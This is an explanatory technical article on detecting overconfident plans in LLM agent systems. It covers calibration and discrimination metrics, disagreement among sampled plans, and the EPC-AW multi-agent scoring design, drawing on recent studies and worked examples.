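# Detecting overconfident plans in LLM agent systems through disagreement among sampled plans and across agents

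## What an overconfident plan is and how overconfidence is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a given text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools, such as a web search or an interpreter that runs the model's Python code. The user sets a task. The model picks a step, a tool carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input. This repeats until the model has an answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps. Some systems divide the work among several agents, often copies of the same model with different instructions and notes. One plans, another operates the tools, and a third may check the results.

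LLM agent systems can fail because a search times out, a script crashes, or the model misreads a table. They can also fail without any such error, when the agent picks a step that looks sensible and runs correctly, but no possible result of it could give the agent what it wanted. In that case, the agent was overconfident about its plan. One proposed way to detect such plans before acting on them is to sample several plans, have more than one agent rate each plan, and treat disagreement as a warning.

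### A plan that runs and a plan that works

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, define a plan as an intermediate goal paired with an action meant to acquire information relevant to that goal through a tool. The definition is part of EPC-AW (the Epistemic Planning Calibration Agentic Workflow), a multi-agent system they designed to counter the kind of failure described in the title. Each round consists of proposing a plan, executing its action and reading the result. The agent adds the result to the information it already holds and bases the next plan on all of it. The agents have at most ten rounds and five tools: plain text generation, Python, Google search, Wikipedia search and a reader for individual web pages.

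Suppose an agent has to find out which of two bridges opened first. Its first plan might have the sub-goal "find the year the northern bridge opened" and the action "look the bridge up on Wikipedia". If the site is down, the execution has failed but the plan is still fine, so the agent should try again. If the article loads but neither it nor any page it could lead to gives the year, the agent should not try again, because the execution succeeded and the plan could never have worked.

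Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) give a starker example in *Agentic Self-Awareness*. A user asks an agent working at a command line to recover eleven records, when only five ever existed. Every command can run without error, and the agent may well recover the five, but no command can produce the other six. Chen and colleagues distinguish feasibility, which depends only on the task, from success, which also depends on the agent. An agent can attempt a feasible task correctly and still fail in execution. They apply this distinction to whole tasks, while Wang and colleagues apply it to single plans. The difference matters because an agent can produce an infeasible plan for an answerable question.

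Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in an appendix. An agent working on a question about Theranos, the Silicon Valley blood-testing start-up, set out to verify a complete list of the company's whistleblowers and their connections to senior US government officials. It issued one Google search after another. The searches were sound, and there was relevant information to find. CBS News, in *Theranos Whistleblower Reportedly Grandson Of George Shultz*, reported that the whistleblower Tyler Shultz was the grandson of a former Secretary of State who sat on the Theranos board. But no source could establish that the list was complete, especially since some of the people who complained may never have done so in public. The run succeeded only after the system narrowed the sub-goal to confirmed whistleblowers, such as Shultz and Erika Cheung, and turned to sources like Wikipedia.

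### Judged and actual feasibility

Wang and colleagues describe the gap with two quantities. J(plan | information at hand) is the agent's own judgement that the action can satisfy the sub-goal, given what the agent has seen so far. E(plan | full facts) indicates whether someone with all the relevant information could in principle justify the plan. J changes from round to round as results come in, while E changes only if the plan or the facts change. When J is higher than E, the agent believes in a plan that the full facts do not support, which Wang and colleagues call "epistemic miscalibration in planning".

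In the Theranos run, J was high because Google is a reasonable place to look for whistleblowers, the query fitted the sub-goal, and earlier searches had found relevant material. E was low because of a fact about public records that was not in the agent's notes.

The gap produces no error message because a tool can report only on the action. A search engine can flag a malformed query or a lost connection, but it has no access to the sub-goal and cannot check whether the results could ever satisfy it. E depends on facts that no component of the system holds, so J cannot be compared with it at the moment of planning. Once the results are in, a checking agent can notice that the sub-goal is still unmet, but this could mean either that a better query is needed or that no query will work. An agent that still rates its plan as workable will assume the first and search again. New information can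 make matters worse by changing J and hiding the signs of an earlier misjudgement, after which the agent may repeat it.

J is abstract, so using it requires getting a number from a model. In EPC-AW, that number is a feasibility score from 1 to 5. The rubric's criteria mostly concern how coherent the plan is, how fully it specifies the tool and its parameters, and how well it is argued from the available context. This is a weakness for measuring overconfidence, because the Theranos plan could do respectably on all of these. The labels are also skewed towards feasibility. A score of 2 means "Mostly Feasible", a 1 means "Weak Feasibility", and the scale has no value for a plan that cannot work at all.

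An agent can also be underconfident. Chen and colleagues describe four combinations of whether an agent believes a task is feasible and whether it actually is. The two mistakes are going ahead with an infeasible task and backing out of a feasible one. A detector that flags every plan would catch all the overconfident ones but be useless, so any measure of overconfidence also has to take the good plans into account.

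### Calibration and discrimination on ten plans

Calibration and discrimination are two easily confused properties of an agent's estimates. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often plans succeed. If an agent gives many plans a 70% chance and 70% of them succeed, it is calibrated at that level, regardless of how any single plan turns out. Discrimination is how well the estimates rank plans, with those that succeed getting higher estimates than those that fail.

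Take ten invented plans, listed with the agent's stated probability of success, the outcome, and the same estimate lowered by 0.40.

| Plan | Stated probability | Outcome | Lowered by 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | success | 0.56 |
| B | 0.94 | failure | 0.54 |
| C | 0.92 | success | 0.52 |
| D | 0.88 | success | 0.48 |
| E | 0.86 | failure | 0.46 |
| F | 0.84 | failure | 0.44 |
| G | 0.82 | failure | 0.42 |
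| H | 0.76 | success | 0.36 |
| I | 0.74 | failure | 0.34 |
| J | 0.68 | failure | 0.28 |

The average stated probability is 0.84 and four plans in ten succeed, so the agent is overconfident by 0.44 on average.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** takes a finer look. One sorts the estimates into bins, finds the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of plans in it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) states this for whole agent runs as

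ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is a bin, N the number of runs, acc the success rate and conf the average confidence. With bins a tenth wide, plans A to C have an average estimate of 0.94 and a success rate of 0.67, a gap of 0.27. D to G average 0.85 and succeed a quarter of the time, a gap of 0.60. H and I have a gap of 0.25, and J, alone in its bin, a gap of 0.68. Weighted by 3, 4, 2 and 1 plans out of ten, these come to 0.44. That equals the average overconfidence, as it must when the estimates are too high in every bin.

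**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and no bins are needed. Plan A contributes (0.96 − 1)² = 0.0016 and plan B contributes 0.94² = 0.8836. The score over all ten is 0.41.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. If there are no ties, it is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. Plan A has a higher estimate than all six failures, C and D are each higher than five, and H is higher than two. The success therefore has the higher estimate in 18 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

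The next table includes the results of lowering every estimate by 0.40. Its third row is for an agent that ignores the plans and gives each one a probability of 0.40, the overall success rate.

| Estimates | Mean | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Lowered by 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 for every plan | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

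Lowering every estimate by the same amount cuts the ECE by more than half but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the plans stay in the same order. The lower estimates add no information about any particular plan. Plan A is still rated highest, so a system that executes the top-rated plan would behave as it did before. But a system that executes only plans rated above a fixed threshold of 0.60 would execute all ten before the change and none after it.

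The constant estimate has a perfect ECE but does not distinguish between plans. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), uses the same kind of predictor to show that calibration alone does not make an estimate informative. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the separation of likely from unlikely successes, which is why the lowered estimates score slightly better on it than the constant.

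Real data show much the same thing. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents were consistently overconfident. They also told reviewing agents to look for bugs before estimating the probability that a patch was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by 0.11 on patches that passed and 0.12 on patches that failed. The ECE improved from 0.42 to 0.30, but the AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55.

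The ECE also depends on how the estimates are grouped into bins. Putting all ten lowered estimates into a single bin reduces the ECE from 0.18 to 0.04, even though the estimates are the same, because errors in opposite directions now cancel. Plan J had a bin to itself, so its gap could not have been small, since one plan either succeeds or fails. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which of two methods looks better, and that small samples bias the ECE. The ten plans here illustrate the calculation, but they are far too few to judge an agent.

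### What the estimates are about

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on five open-weight models answer difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Halfway through a run, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but their success rate was 31%, and the ECE was 0.46. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and the ECE to 0.34, which is still severe overconfidence, but the AUROC had risen from at most 0.60 at the halfway point to 0.85. An agent can therefore be overconfident and still be quite good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and colleagues note that any recalibration that preserves the ranking of the confidence scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, although it can change how many failures a fixed threshold catches.

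Those figures concern the eventual success of the whole run and do not directly measure J against E for a single plan. Halfway through a search, the agent may be reporting its confidence in a direction it is about to abandon. Task success also depends on both the plan's feasibility and its execution, so a run with a sound plan may fail because of a botched tool call.

Measuring judgements of feasibility directly requires tasks whose feasibility is known in advance. Chen and colleagues made such tasks by altering feasible ones, for example by removing a prerequisite or adding a conflicting requirement. They asked an agent running on GPT-5.5 for the probability that each task was feasible. On command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.89 and an ECE of 0.19. On simulated retail service requests, the AUROC fell to 0.63 and the ECE rose to 0.31. A good score in one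 setting is therefore a poor guide to how well a model recognises infeasible requests in another.

Multiplying calibrated estimates for single rounds also doesn't reliably give a calibrated estimate for the whole run. Lin and colleagues prove this with a coin example. Suppose two rounds both succeed when a fair coin lands heads and both fail when it lands tails. An estimate of one half is perfectly calibrated for each round, and the product is one quarter, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second round instead succeeds only on tails, the estimates are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still one quarter, but the run never succeeds.

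These measures do not capture how many tasks a system completes, so an evaluation of a planning check should report success rate, calibration and discrimination separately, as *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does. A system may complete more tasks because it generates better plans, without becoming any better at recognising bad ones. It may also recognise bad plans reliably but have no better plan to use instead.

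### Disagreement as evidence of doubt

At planning time there are no outcomes from which to compute any of this, but a system can collect several judgements and compare them. For a given plan and set of facts, E has one value, but J can have many, because assessors hold different notes and because a model that samples its output can answer the same question differently on two occasions. If one assessor gives a plan a 5 and another gives it a 2, the rating depends on who was asked, and the evidence has not settled it. This can happen even when both assessors are well calibrated, since one may know of a failed search that the other never saw.

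Disagreement of this kind is a fairly weak reason for doubt. It does not show which assessor is right, and two assessors may disagree because they read the scale differently. Two sampled plans may also differ because there are two good ways to find the same fact.

Agreement among assessors is weak evidence that a plan will work. Assessors that share a model, a rubric and a blind spot will give matching scores to a plan that cannot work. Lin and colleagues note that agents may share training histories, so their agreement reflects correlated errors rather than independent support. Using different models does not necessarily solve this problem. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before any work had begun, whether coding tasks would succeed. All three gave the same verdict on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared verdicts were correct. Five copies of a model might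 all rate the Theranos search as feasible for the same reasons, even though no source could show that the list was complete.

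## Sampling candidate plans and measuring how much they differ

To measure sample disagreement, a system needs several candidate plans for the same round. The measured disagreement depends partly on the model's uncertainty, but also on how the system prompts for plans, how random the sampling is, how many it draws and when it counts two plans as the same.

### Separate calls or one list

A system can get ten plans by sending the same prompt ten times or by sending one prompt that asks for ten plans. Separate calls give independent draws, so if six of the ten plans are the same, the model's probability of writing that plan is probably around 0.6. When one prompt asks for all ten, the model writes each plan with the earlier ones in its input, and the request for alternatives discourages repeats. The model may list ten different plans even if it would have written the same plan in nine of ten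 separate calls, so counts from a list are a poor measure of the model's uncertainty.

Lists of plans are better for finding alternatives. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that writes up to four competing plans per task and decides how many to write. It averaged 3.35 plans. In one simulated household task, the agent had to heat a tomato and throw it away. One plan assumed that the tomato was in the fridge, and the other that it was on the countertop. A disagreement measure would score this as an even split, although it is sensible to plan for both places.

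Separate calls are independent only if nothing carries over between them. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) used stateless tools and a new random seed for each run, and warns that runs would not be independent if earlier ones had modified a database they use. This is less of a worry for plans that haven't been executed.

The prompt should also stay the same across samples. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes variation among sampled responses from perturbation consistency, which is how stable a model's answers are when someone rewords the problem without changing its meaning. Using ten differently worded prompts would mix the two, making it impossible to tell whether the plans differ because of the model's uncertainty or its sensitivity to wording.

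### Temperature and number of samples

A model generates text by drawing each token (a word or part of one) from a probability distribution. Temperature controls how flat that distribution is. At zero, the model should pick the most likely token every time, and at higher settings it picks less likely tokens more often.

Raising the temperature therefore tends to raise disagreement, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Mehta tested this with five runs on each of 20 questions. Between temperatures 0 and 0.7, the average number of distinct action sequences rose from 1.0 to 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 1.0 to 2.2 for Gemini 3 Pro, while accuracy stayed at 85% for Claude and 75% for Gemini. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 distinct sequences even at temperature 0. A disagreement threshold chosen for one model and temperature may therefore be wrong for another.

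Gemini 3 Pro also gave identical sequences in over 99% of runs at first, because the service did not fully apply the temperature setting unless a second sampling setting was changed. A system relying on agreement would have treated almost every question as settled. It makes sense to test the sampler on a prompt with many acceptable answers before trusting it.

Drawing more samples makes confidence estimates more precise but takes more compute. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) used 40 answers per question in its main experiments. It found that three to five answers already gave much more reliable confidence estimates than one, and that the improvement usually levelled off after 15 to 20. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for discrimination, with the average AUROC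 of answer agreement on psychology questions rising from 0.63 with two samples to 0.70 with five and 0.73 with eight. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Brier scores generally improved from five to ten to twenty samples, though not for every model and dataset.

Those results are about judging answers. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) instead measured task success, sampling several next actions at each step and executing the most common one. On WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks, success rose from 38.8% with one sample to 43.2% with ten, then fell slightly with twenty, which used twice as many tokens as ten. Wang and colleagues varied the number of candidates in EPC-AW from one to nine.

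Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often the model would write its most likely plan. Mehta gives a 95% margin of error of √(ln 40 / 2k) for k samples. That is 0.78 for three samples, which is too wide to be useful, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty. The margin is conservative, but it assumes the plan was chosen before sampling. In practice the system picks whichever plan is most common in the sample, which biases the estimate upwards, especially when the sample is small. If a model is equally likely to write either of two plans, the larger group will on average make up 62% of ten samples and 75% of three.

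### Actions, tools, plans or runs

Suppose the agent has to find out which of two bridges opened first and draws ten plans for its first round. Six look up the northern bridge's opening year on Wikipedia, three look up the southern bridge's year there, and one searches Google for a page comparing the two. The plans split 9/1 when grouped by tool and 6/3/1 when grouped by sub-goal and action. Most of that disagreement is harmless, since the agent needs both years and can look them up in either order. If it completed all ten runs, they might well end with the same answer.

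Comparing only the choice of tool is the crudest measure, because two Google searches count as agreement even if one of them could never find anything useful. Comparing next actions also includes the query or the page. If the agent can choose only from a fixed list of actions, it may not need to sample at all. *Seek Before You Move* (2026), on agents that navigate from images and instructions, scores each possible action by the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, then rescales the scores to add up to one. This requires access to those probabilities, which commercial models often do not provide. It also cannot score every possible web search, because there is no fixed list of queries.

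Longer plans can differ in more ways, so ten six-step plans may form ten groups even if they all begin with the same step. Whole runs also show what happened when the agent acted, but they come too late to check a plan before execution. Repeated runs are affordable when the agent only reads documents. Mehta put the cost of three runs per question at $0.03 to $0.15. An agent that sends emails or edits a live database cannot safely run the same task three times.

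### Grouping plans by meaning

Counting distinct plans requires a rule for when two plans are the same. Lyu and colleagues used a text pattern to extract a short final answer from each output and compared the answers, which works for numbers and multiple-choice letters. This method would fail for plans because "find the year the northern bridge opened" and "find the northern bridge's opening date" would count as different plans.

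Semantic entropy is a standard way to measure how much free-text responses differ. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* describes it as grouping responses that express the same answer in different words, then computing the entropy over the groups. Another LLM can do the grouping. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a prompt for a judge that decides whether several agents have reached the same answer. The judge must accept aliases, abbreviations and spelling variants, and reject answers that name a different entity, give a different date or overlap only partially.

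For plans, the judge could compare the sub-goal, the tool and the agent's request to the tool. The system puts the first plan in a group, then compares each later plan with one member of every existing group. It adds the plan to a matching group or, if there is none, starts a new one. The resulting groups can depend on the order of the plans, because two plans that match a third may not match each other. For example, a judge may match "find the northern bridge's history" with both "find when the northern bridge opened" and "find who built the northern bridge", but not match those two with each other.

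The right level of detail for comparing plans depends on what the system is meant to detect. Ten plans to search for the complete list of Theranos whistleblowers could count as ten different plans if grouped by query, but they would agree completely if grouped by sub-goal, and all of them would fail. If the purpose is to find plans that cannot work, it seems best to group plans that would fail for the same reason.

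### Share, gap and entropy

Once the plans are in groups, let p₁ be the fraction of plans in the largest group, p₂ the fraction in the next largest, and so on. Three measures are in common use:

- **Agreement share** is p₁.
- **The gap** is p₁ − p₂. Lyu and colleagues call it the first-second distance.
- **Entropy** is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 if all the plans are in one group, and for ten plans it reaches its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30, if no two are the same.

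A higher share or gap means more agreement, while a higher entropy means less. One set of ten plans might split into groups of six, three and one, while another has one group of six and four plans that each differ from all the others.

| Groups | Share | Gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/3/1 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats |
| 6/1/1/1/1 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.31 + 4 × 0.23 = 1.23 nats |

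The share is the same for both sets, and the other two measures rank them in opposite orders. The 6/1/1/1/1 set is more settled by the gap, because its second-largest group has only one plan, but less settled by entropy, because its plans are spread over more groups.

Both rankings are valid. The gap is useful for judging whether a few more samples might change the leading plan, while entropy is useful for judging how many different approaches the model might take.

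Lyu and colleagues divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers and subtract the result from 1, so a higher score means more consistency. The 6/3/1 set then scores 1 − 0.90/ln 3 = 0.18, and the 6/1/1/1/1 set scores 1 − 1.23/ln 5 = 0.24. This reverses the ranking by raw entropy and matches the ranking by gap, because the divisor grows with the number of groups. An even 5/5 split scores 0, the same as ten plans with nothing in common. If all the plans agree, the formula divides zero by zero, so the program has to set the score to 1 as a special case.

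A fixed divisor avoids this. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) divides by the logarithm of the number of possible responses to a multiple-choice question, including an invalid one. Plans have no fixed set of possible responses, but one can divide by the logarithm of the number of samples instead. With ten samples, dividing by ln 10 gives 0.39 for the 6/3/1 set and 0.53 for the 6/1/1/1/1 set, which keeps the order of the raw entropies. An entropy threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which version of entropy it applies to.

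### How well the measures are calibrated

Lyu and colleagues studied all three measures in a paper at the AI conference AAAI 2025. They noted that earlier work on calibration by sampling had looked only at agreement, and they wanted measures that also used the rest of the answer distribution. They tested eleven models on nine datasets covering mathematics, multi-step questions, family relations and planning. For each question, they took the most common of the 40 answers and treated the share, gap or normalised entropy as the probability that it was correct.

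On GPT-4, the Brier scores were 0.114 for the gap, 0.116 for entropy and 0.119 for the share, against 0.154 for the better of two ways of asking the model for its confidence. On LLaMA-70B, the share did best at 0.154, while the model's own token probabilities scored 0.252. The sampling measures had a similar advantage on most of the other models. These models are all several generations old and the best measure varied among them, so the ranking of the three measures is unlikely to be reliable for current models.

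The planning dataset was SayCan, which comes from work on robots that follow spoken or written requests. On SayCan, the share was the best of the three measures for every model except GPT-3.5-turbo. SayCan was also the only one of four datasets where drawing more samples did not clearly improve the Brier score. Lyu and colleagues suggest this may be because the dataset is easy. These results only weakly support using the measures on an agent's plans, because the model wrote its whole plan at once, with no tool results to revise it by. The test was also whether the most common plan was correct, which is a different problem from choosing a next step when some of the evidence is missing.

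### Mehta's study of repeated runs

Mehta studied agents that do use tools. Each agent alternated between reasoning, acting and reading the result. It could search for documents by keyword, retrieve one in full, or finish with an answer. The tasks were 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. Four models answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

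Mehta counted the distinct action sequences among the ten runs. He classed a question as consistent for a model if the runs produced at most two sequences, and inconsistent if they produced four or more. The table includes the best single measure Mehta found for predicting that a model's most common answer was wrong.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Consistent questions | Inconsistent questions | Best predictor of failure | AUROC |
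|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | Answer entropy | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | Answer entropy | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | Answer entropy | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | Number of sequences | 0.78 |

The gap in accuracy is large for all four models, but the AUROCs are modest. They are probably also somewhat inflated, since Mehta chose the best measure for each model after seeing the results. For three of the four, that measure was the entropy of the final answers, which a system can compute only after several complete runs. The signal was weakest for the two most consistent models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. If that pattern holds, the method may become less useful as agents become more consistent.

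Disagreement did better than asking the agents how confident they were. On 100 of the questions, with five runs each, behavioural consistency had AUROCs of 0.65 for Claude, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.48 respectively, and combining the two measures did not help. Agreement among answers was imperfectly calibrated as a probability of success, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.09 for Llama and 0.17 for Gemini.

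Mehta also tried taking the majority answer of three runs, which improved accuracy by at most two percentage points because runs that share an early mistake can outvote the rest. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. For Gemini, the same rule raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%, even though its action sequences were the best failure signal in the study, so agreement on answers is evidently different from agreement on actions.

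Much of the signal comes from question difficulty, since hard questions produce both more varied runs and more wrong answers. Mehta sorted the questions by the average accuracy of all four models. Among the 132 easiest, the accuracy advantage of questions with consistent runs over those with inconsistent runs shrank to 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and vanished for Claude, which got over 90% right either way. Among the 36 hardest, the advantage reversed for three models, but only because Mehta's matching rule marked some correct answers wrong, such as "Kelly Osbourne" where the answer key had "Kelly Lee Osbourne". Under a more lenient rule, the advantage was positive for all four.

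*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about coding agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a predictor using only fixed properties of the task reaches an AUROC of 0.84 before the agent has done anything. That may help decide which tasks to attempt, but it cannot show that a particular run is going wrong or distinguish between ten plans for the same task, because the task's properties are the same for every run and plan. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) adds that disagreement is informative only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because easy tasks, where every action succeeds, and hard ones, where every action fails, both produce agreement.

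Mehta compared sequences of actions that agents had carried out, rather than plans they had yet to execute. After the first search, each run bases its next step on its own results, so two runs can diverge because they have read different documents. Candidate plans for a single round, however, all start from the same notes.

Agreement early in the run is the closest thing to a check before execution. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with only 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right on 71.7% of the questions where its runs diverged early and 85.8% of those where they diverged late, and Mehta concludes that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run. Mehta also reports an average pairwise agreement of 0.74 for Claude at step two, which is too low to fit so few early divergences unless the two figures count actions differently.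 Agreement at step two was a poor predictor of whether the majority answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.60 for Claude, 0.58 for Gemini, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama.

The four models ranked in the same order of consistency in a further test on 50 SWE-bench tasks, but that test cannot show whether disagreement predicted failure because it lacks success rates for each task.

### Whether declared plans predict actions

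Variation among unexecuted plans can predict an agent's behaviour only if the agent follows its plans. Oota and colleagues tested whether agents do this, using three open-weight models on household, web and coding tasks. In one condition, the model wrote a plan, and a general-purpose agent running on the same model received it in its input. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out all the plan's checkable steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

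On three of the four benchmarks, agents preserved the declared plan in only 12–45% of runs, depending on the model (the abstract's range of 22–45% leaves out the lowest result). On WebArena, a set of web tasks, they did so in 42–68% of runs. Agents preserved longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they preserved 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because two people who checked 100 of these runs agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and the program agreed with them at about the same rate.

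Two six-step plans that differ only in their last step may therefore lead to the same behaviour, because the agent may depart from the plan before reaching that step. Identical plans can also lead to different runs. This is an inference from how agents treat single plans, since these figures do not compare the spread of several declared plans with the spread of the runs that follow. It is a reason to compare next steps rather than long plans. In a system like EPC-AW, where a plan is one sub-goal with one action, the agent has less room to depart from it.

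Plans still influence what agents do. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel, Jabbarvand and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of coding agents and found that a standard plan improved their results, while a poor one was worse than no plan. Periodic reminders of the plan also helped. But agents often fail even with good plans. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents given plans written by people completed only 38.5% of the plans and 36.4% of the tasks.

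The departures matter less if the software forces the agent to follow its plan. Oota and colleagues built such executors, including one that carries out each competing plan from a fresh start and has a judge select the best run. With DeepSeek-V4, this executor solved 92% of the household tasks, compared with 48% for the agent that only had a plan in its input. Three ordinary runs with the same judge solved 53%, so the improvement did not come only from having several attempts. Disagreement among plans helped here by supplying alternatives, but the judge chose among finished runs, which is much easier than choosing among plans.

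Oota and colleagues also had an LLM rate household plans from 0 to 3 based only on the goal, the available tools and the plan. The ratings barely correlated with success (never above 0.18). DeepSeek-V4's step-by-step plans received an average rating of 2.84 and solved 64% of the tasks, while its sets of competing plans averaged 2.53 and solved 91%.

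## Having agents score the plans separately

An assessor that sees only a plan's text may respond mainly to how well the plan reads. That would explain why the ratings of household plans that Oota and colleagues collected were barely related to whether the plans succeeded. Adding assessors helps only if they differ in ways relevant to judging feasibility. For example, five copies of a model given the same prompt and notes and sampled at temperature 0 should all give the same score.

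EPC-AW makes its assessors differ by giving them separate roles and notes. They all run on the same model, which was Qwen3-Coder-30B in the main experiments.

### Three agents with different notes

In each round, the Planner writes nine candidate plans in a single call at a temperature of 0.9. The Planner, Executor and Diagnoser then all score the plans at temperature 0, so the Planner also scores its own plans. Once the system has chosen a plan, the Executor runs the tool and the Diagnoser checks whether the result meets the plan.

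The agents share one memory, which holds the user's question, a description of each role and the evidence from successful rounds. Each agent also has a private memory. In an invented example, the user asks which of two bridges opened first. In round 1, the agents found the southern bridge's opening year on Wikipedia. In round 2, they found that the Wikipedia article on the northern bridge did not mention a year, and in round 3 a Google search for the opening ceremony found nothing. The private memories at the start of round 4 would be as follows.

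| Agent | Rounds it keeps | Contents in the bridge run |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Those whose result did not meet the plan | The two failed searches |
| Executor | All of them | All three searches |
| Diagnoser | Those whose result met the plan | The successful look-up |

Suppose one of the new candidates is to search Wikipedia again for the northern bridge's year. The Planner and the Executor have a record of that search failing. The Diagnoser judged the search a failure but has no record of it, because its memory keeps only successes, so it may well score the plan higher than the other two do. This disagreement comes from the Diagnoser missing a relevant fact, so the lower scores are more credible. A system that stores the reason with each score can distinguish this case from one where the evidence is mixed.

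The private memories also overlap a lot. They are all empty in the first round, so only the role descriptions can make the scores differ then. The Planner and the Executor hold the same history if every round so far has failed, and the Executor and the Diagnoser hold the same history if every round has succeeded. Wang and colleagues define the Executor's memory as the complete history, although they also write that no single agent can access it.

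Notes on failed attempts are probably the most useful ones for spotting a weakly grounded plan. In the Theranos run, for example, the only sign that no source had a complete list of whistleblowers was that repeated searches had failed to find one. Hiding such failures from an assessor makes its scores differ more from the others' without making them more accurate. It seems better to show every assessor the failures and vary something else, such as which documents each one has read in full.

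### Own scores and predicted scores

Each agent also predicts how the other two will score every plan. When the Planner predicts the Diagnoser's scores, the system puts the Diagnoser's role description in the prompt but keeps the Planner's memory. Each plan therefore gets three scores and six predictions. These are invented numbers for the repeated Wikipedia search:

| Agent | Own score | Prediction for Planner | Prediction for Executor | Prediction for Diagnoser |
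|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Executor | 2 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Diagnoser | 5 | 5 | 4 | – |

The Diagnoser predicts that the Planner will give the plan a 5, but the Planner gives it a 2. The prediction is wrong because the Diagnoser's notes don't include the failed search, and the Diagnoser can't use information that only the Planner has seen.

This matters because IPS, the part of EPC-AW that chooses the plan, compares each agent's own score with the average of its predictions. Wang and colleagues describe the predictions as evaluations under alternative information states. But the agent's memory is the same for its own score and its predictions, so only the role description changes. The effect of different information appears in the first column of numbers, where the agents' own scores are 2, 2 and 5.

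The scoring adds little time. Wang and colleagues count six evaluation calls per round, which can run in parallel and take about three seconds each, compared with about 80 seconds for a Google search. However, writing and scoring several plans roughly doubles the number of tokens.

### What the rubric rewards

Under EPC-AW's rubric, a plan gets a 5 if it is coherent, fully specifies its tool and parameters, and has complete reasoning based on the available information. A plan that could use minor refinements gets a 4, and one that leaves the reader to infer some steps gets a 3. Plans with ambiguous parameters or unstated assumptions get a 2, and those with vague reasoning or a poorly matched tool get a 1.

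A weakly grounded plan can score well on all of these criteria. "Search Google for a complete list of Theranos whistleblowers and their links to senior US officials" names a suitable tool, has a precise query and fits its sub-goal, so it could reasonably get a 4. "See what Wikipedia has on people who complained about Theranos" doesn't name a page or specify what the agent hopes to find, so it might get a 2. Yet the vaguer plan is closer to the one that worked. The rubric comes closest to covering feasibility in its description of a 5, which requires the tool and parameters to be sufficient "in principle" for the sub-goal, but the assessor still has to judge sufficiency from the same incomplete notes.

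A rubric for finding weakly grounded plans could have the scoring agent state what result would satisfy the sub-goal, and what in the notes suggests that the chosen source contains it. The rubric would also need a lowest score for plans that cannot work. It may help to split the rating in two. In *Uncertainty in Action*, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) ask agents playing the video game Minecraft how confident they are that they have perceived their surroundings correctly and, separately, how confident they are in their plan. For a research agent, one rating would cover whether the notes are right, and the other whether the action can reach the sub-goal.

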